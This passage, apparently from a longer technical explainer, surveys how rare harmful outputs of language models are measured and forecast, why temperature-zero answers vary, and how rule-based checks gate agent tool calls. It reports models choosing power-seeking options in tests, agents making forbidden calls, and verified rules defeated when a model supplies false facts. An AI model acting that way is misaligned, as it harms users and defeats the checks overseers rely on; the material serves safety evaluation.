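*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. It compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and used another language model to judge which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

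| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Much of this difference comes from the number of answers sampled, since a single answer would usually have been harmless too. The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer through error alone. But given the result for Olmo, an error rate that was the same for every model could account for at most 17.9% of requests.

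The greedy answer is more informative when the model has no reason to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that models had answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. Even at a temperature of 2, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful. That is reassuring for a single answer, but a 1% rate still means about ten harmful answers in a thousand.

### Estimating and forecasting rare answers

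Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They draw answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for models whose internals the tester cannot see.

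The estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request may not hold for similar requests. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without changing their meaning, the probability sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore predict the risk from requests that nobody has tested. For each tested request, they estimate the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

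−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

and fit C and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test. With every tenfold increase in n, −ln Q(n) then shrinks by the same factor. For example, if Q is 0.1% for 100 requests and 1% for 1,000, the formula predicts 4.6% for 10,000 and 13% for 100,000.

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In tests on Claude models from 2024, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

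They also varied the instructions that assign a model its role and asked it multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which was a misaligned action such as seeking power. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was only 0.05. With two answers, a probability above 0.5 also makes the misaligned action the greedy choice, so this experiment closely resembles the robot's ranking check. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended tasks. The forecasts also depend on future requests coming from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold if users change how they ask.

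### Temperature zero is not always repeatable

Greedy decoding may not give the same answer to the same prompt every time, although in theory it should. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had given the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

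The cause is that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change the greedy choice when two tokens are nearly tied. The calculation is repeatable for the same group of requests, but a user can't control how busy the server is, so the answer can depend on server load as well as the prompt.

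The company's solution keeps the order of addition the same for every group size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead reduces the rounding errors by storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

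Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. The program that samples answers and the program that updates the weights may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this difference or made the two programs' results identical.

Safety tests show similar instability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply changed between repeated runs 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single greedy test is therefore weak evidence even about the greedy policy, unless engineers also control how the server performs its calculations.

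### A fixed rule for every tool call

The post-condition still works if engineers apply it to the finished tool call. Let c be the call the agent proposes, d the relevant data, and R(c, d) a rule that an ordinary program can evaluate. If the software executes a call only when R(c, d) is true, every executed call satisfies the rule. This check is a shield that acts on whole calls, so the guarantee holds for any model and any sampling temperature.

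An airline could let an agent cancel a booking only if the booking record shows a refundable fare. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests such checks, written as small Python functions that compare a call's arguments with a database. In its benchmark, the tools carry out forbidden calls without an error message, and the final state of the database determines whether the agent succeeded. The paper finds that blocking forbidden calls can raise the success rate as well as prevent violations, because a forbidden change can make the task impossible to finish.

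Writing rules by hand takes time. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules automatically. The rules allow or block a tool call within microseconds without using a language model, and they rely only on tool results and the user's messages. For example, if a cancellation requires the customer's consent, the model's claim that the customer agreed is not enough.

A verified rule can still allow a forbidden action if it is given false facts. *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies the code of each rule but uses a language model to fill in the values that the code checks. If the model enters "refundable" for a nonrefundable fare, the verified code will allow the cancellation.

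The rule itself may also be wrong or incomplete. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that a rule that gives consistent verdicts is not necessarily correct, and recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people. Suppose a rule limits each refund to £100. Ten permitted refunds to the same customer could still total £1,000, so a limit on the total has to count refunds already paid. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can take earlier events into account, including those caused by other agents.

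Some requirements are hard to write as rules. A program can check the amount of a refund, but it can't reliably check whether the agent's explanation misled the customer. Engineers still depend on estimates of how often the model produces harmful text.
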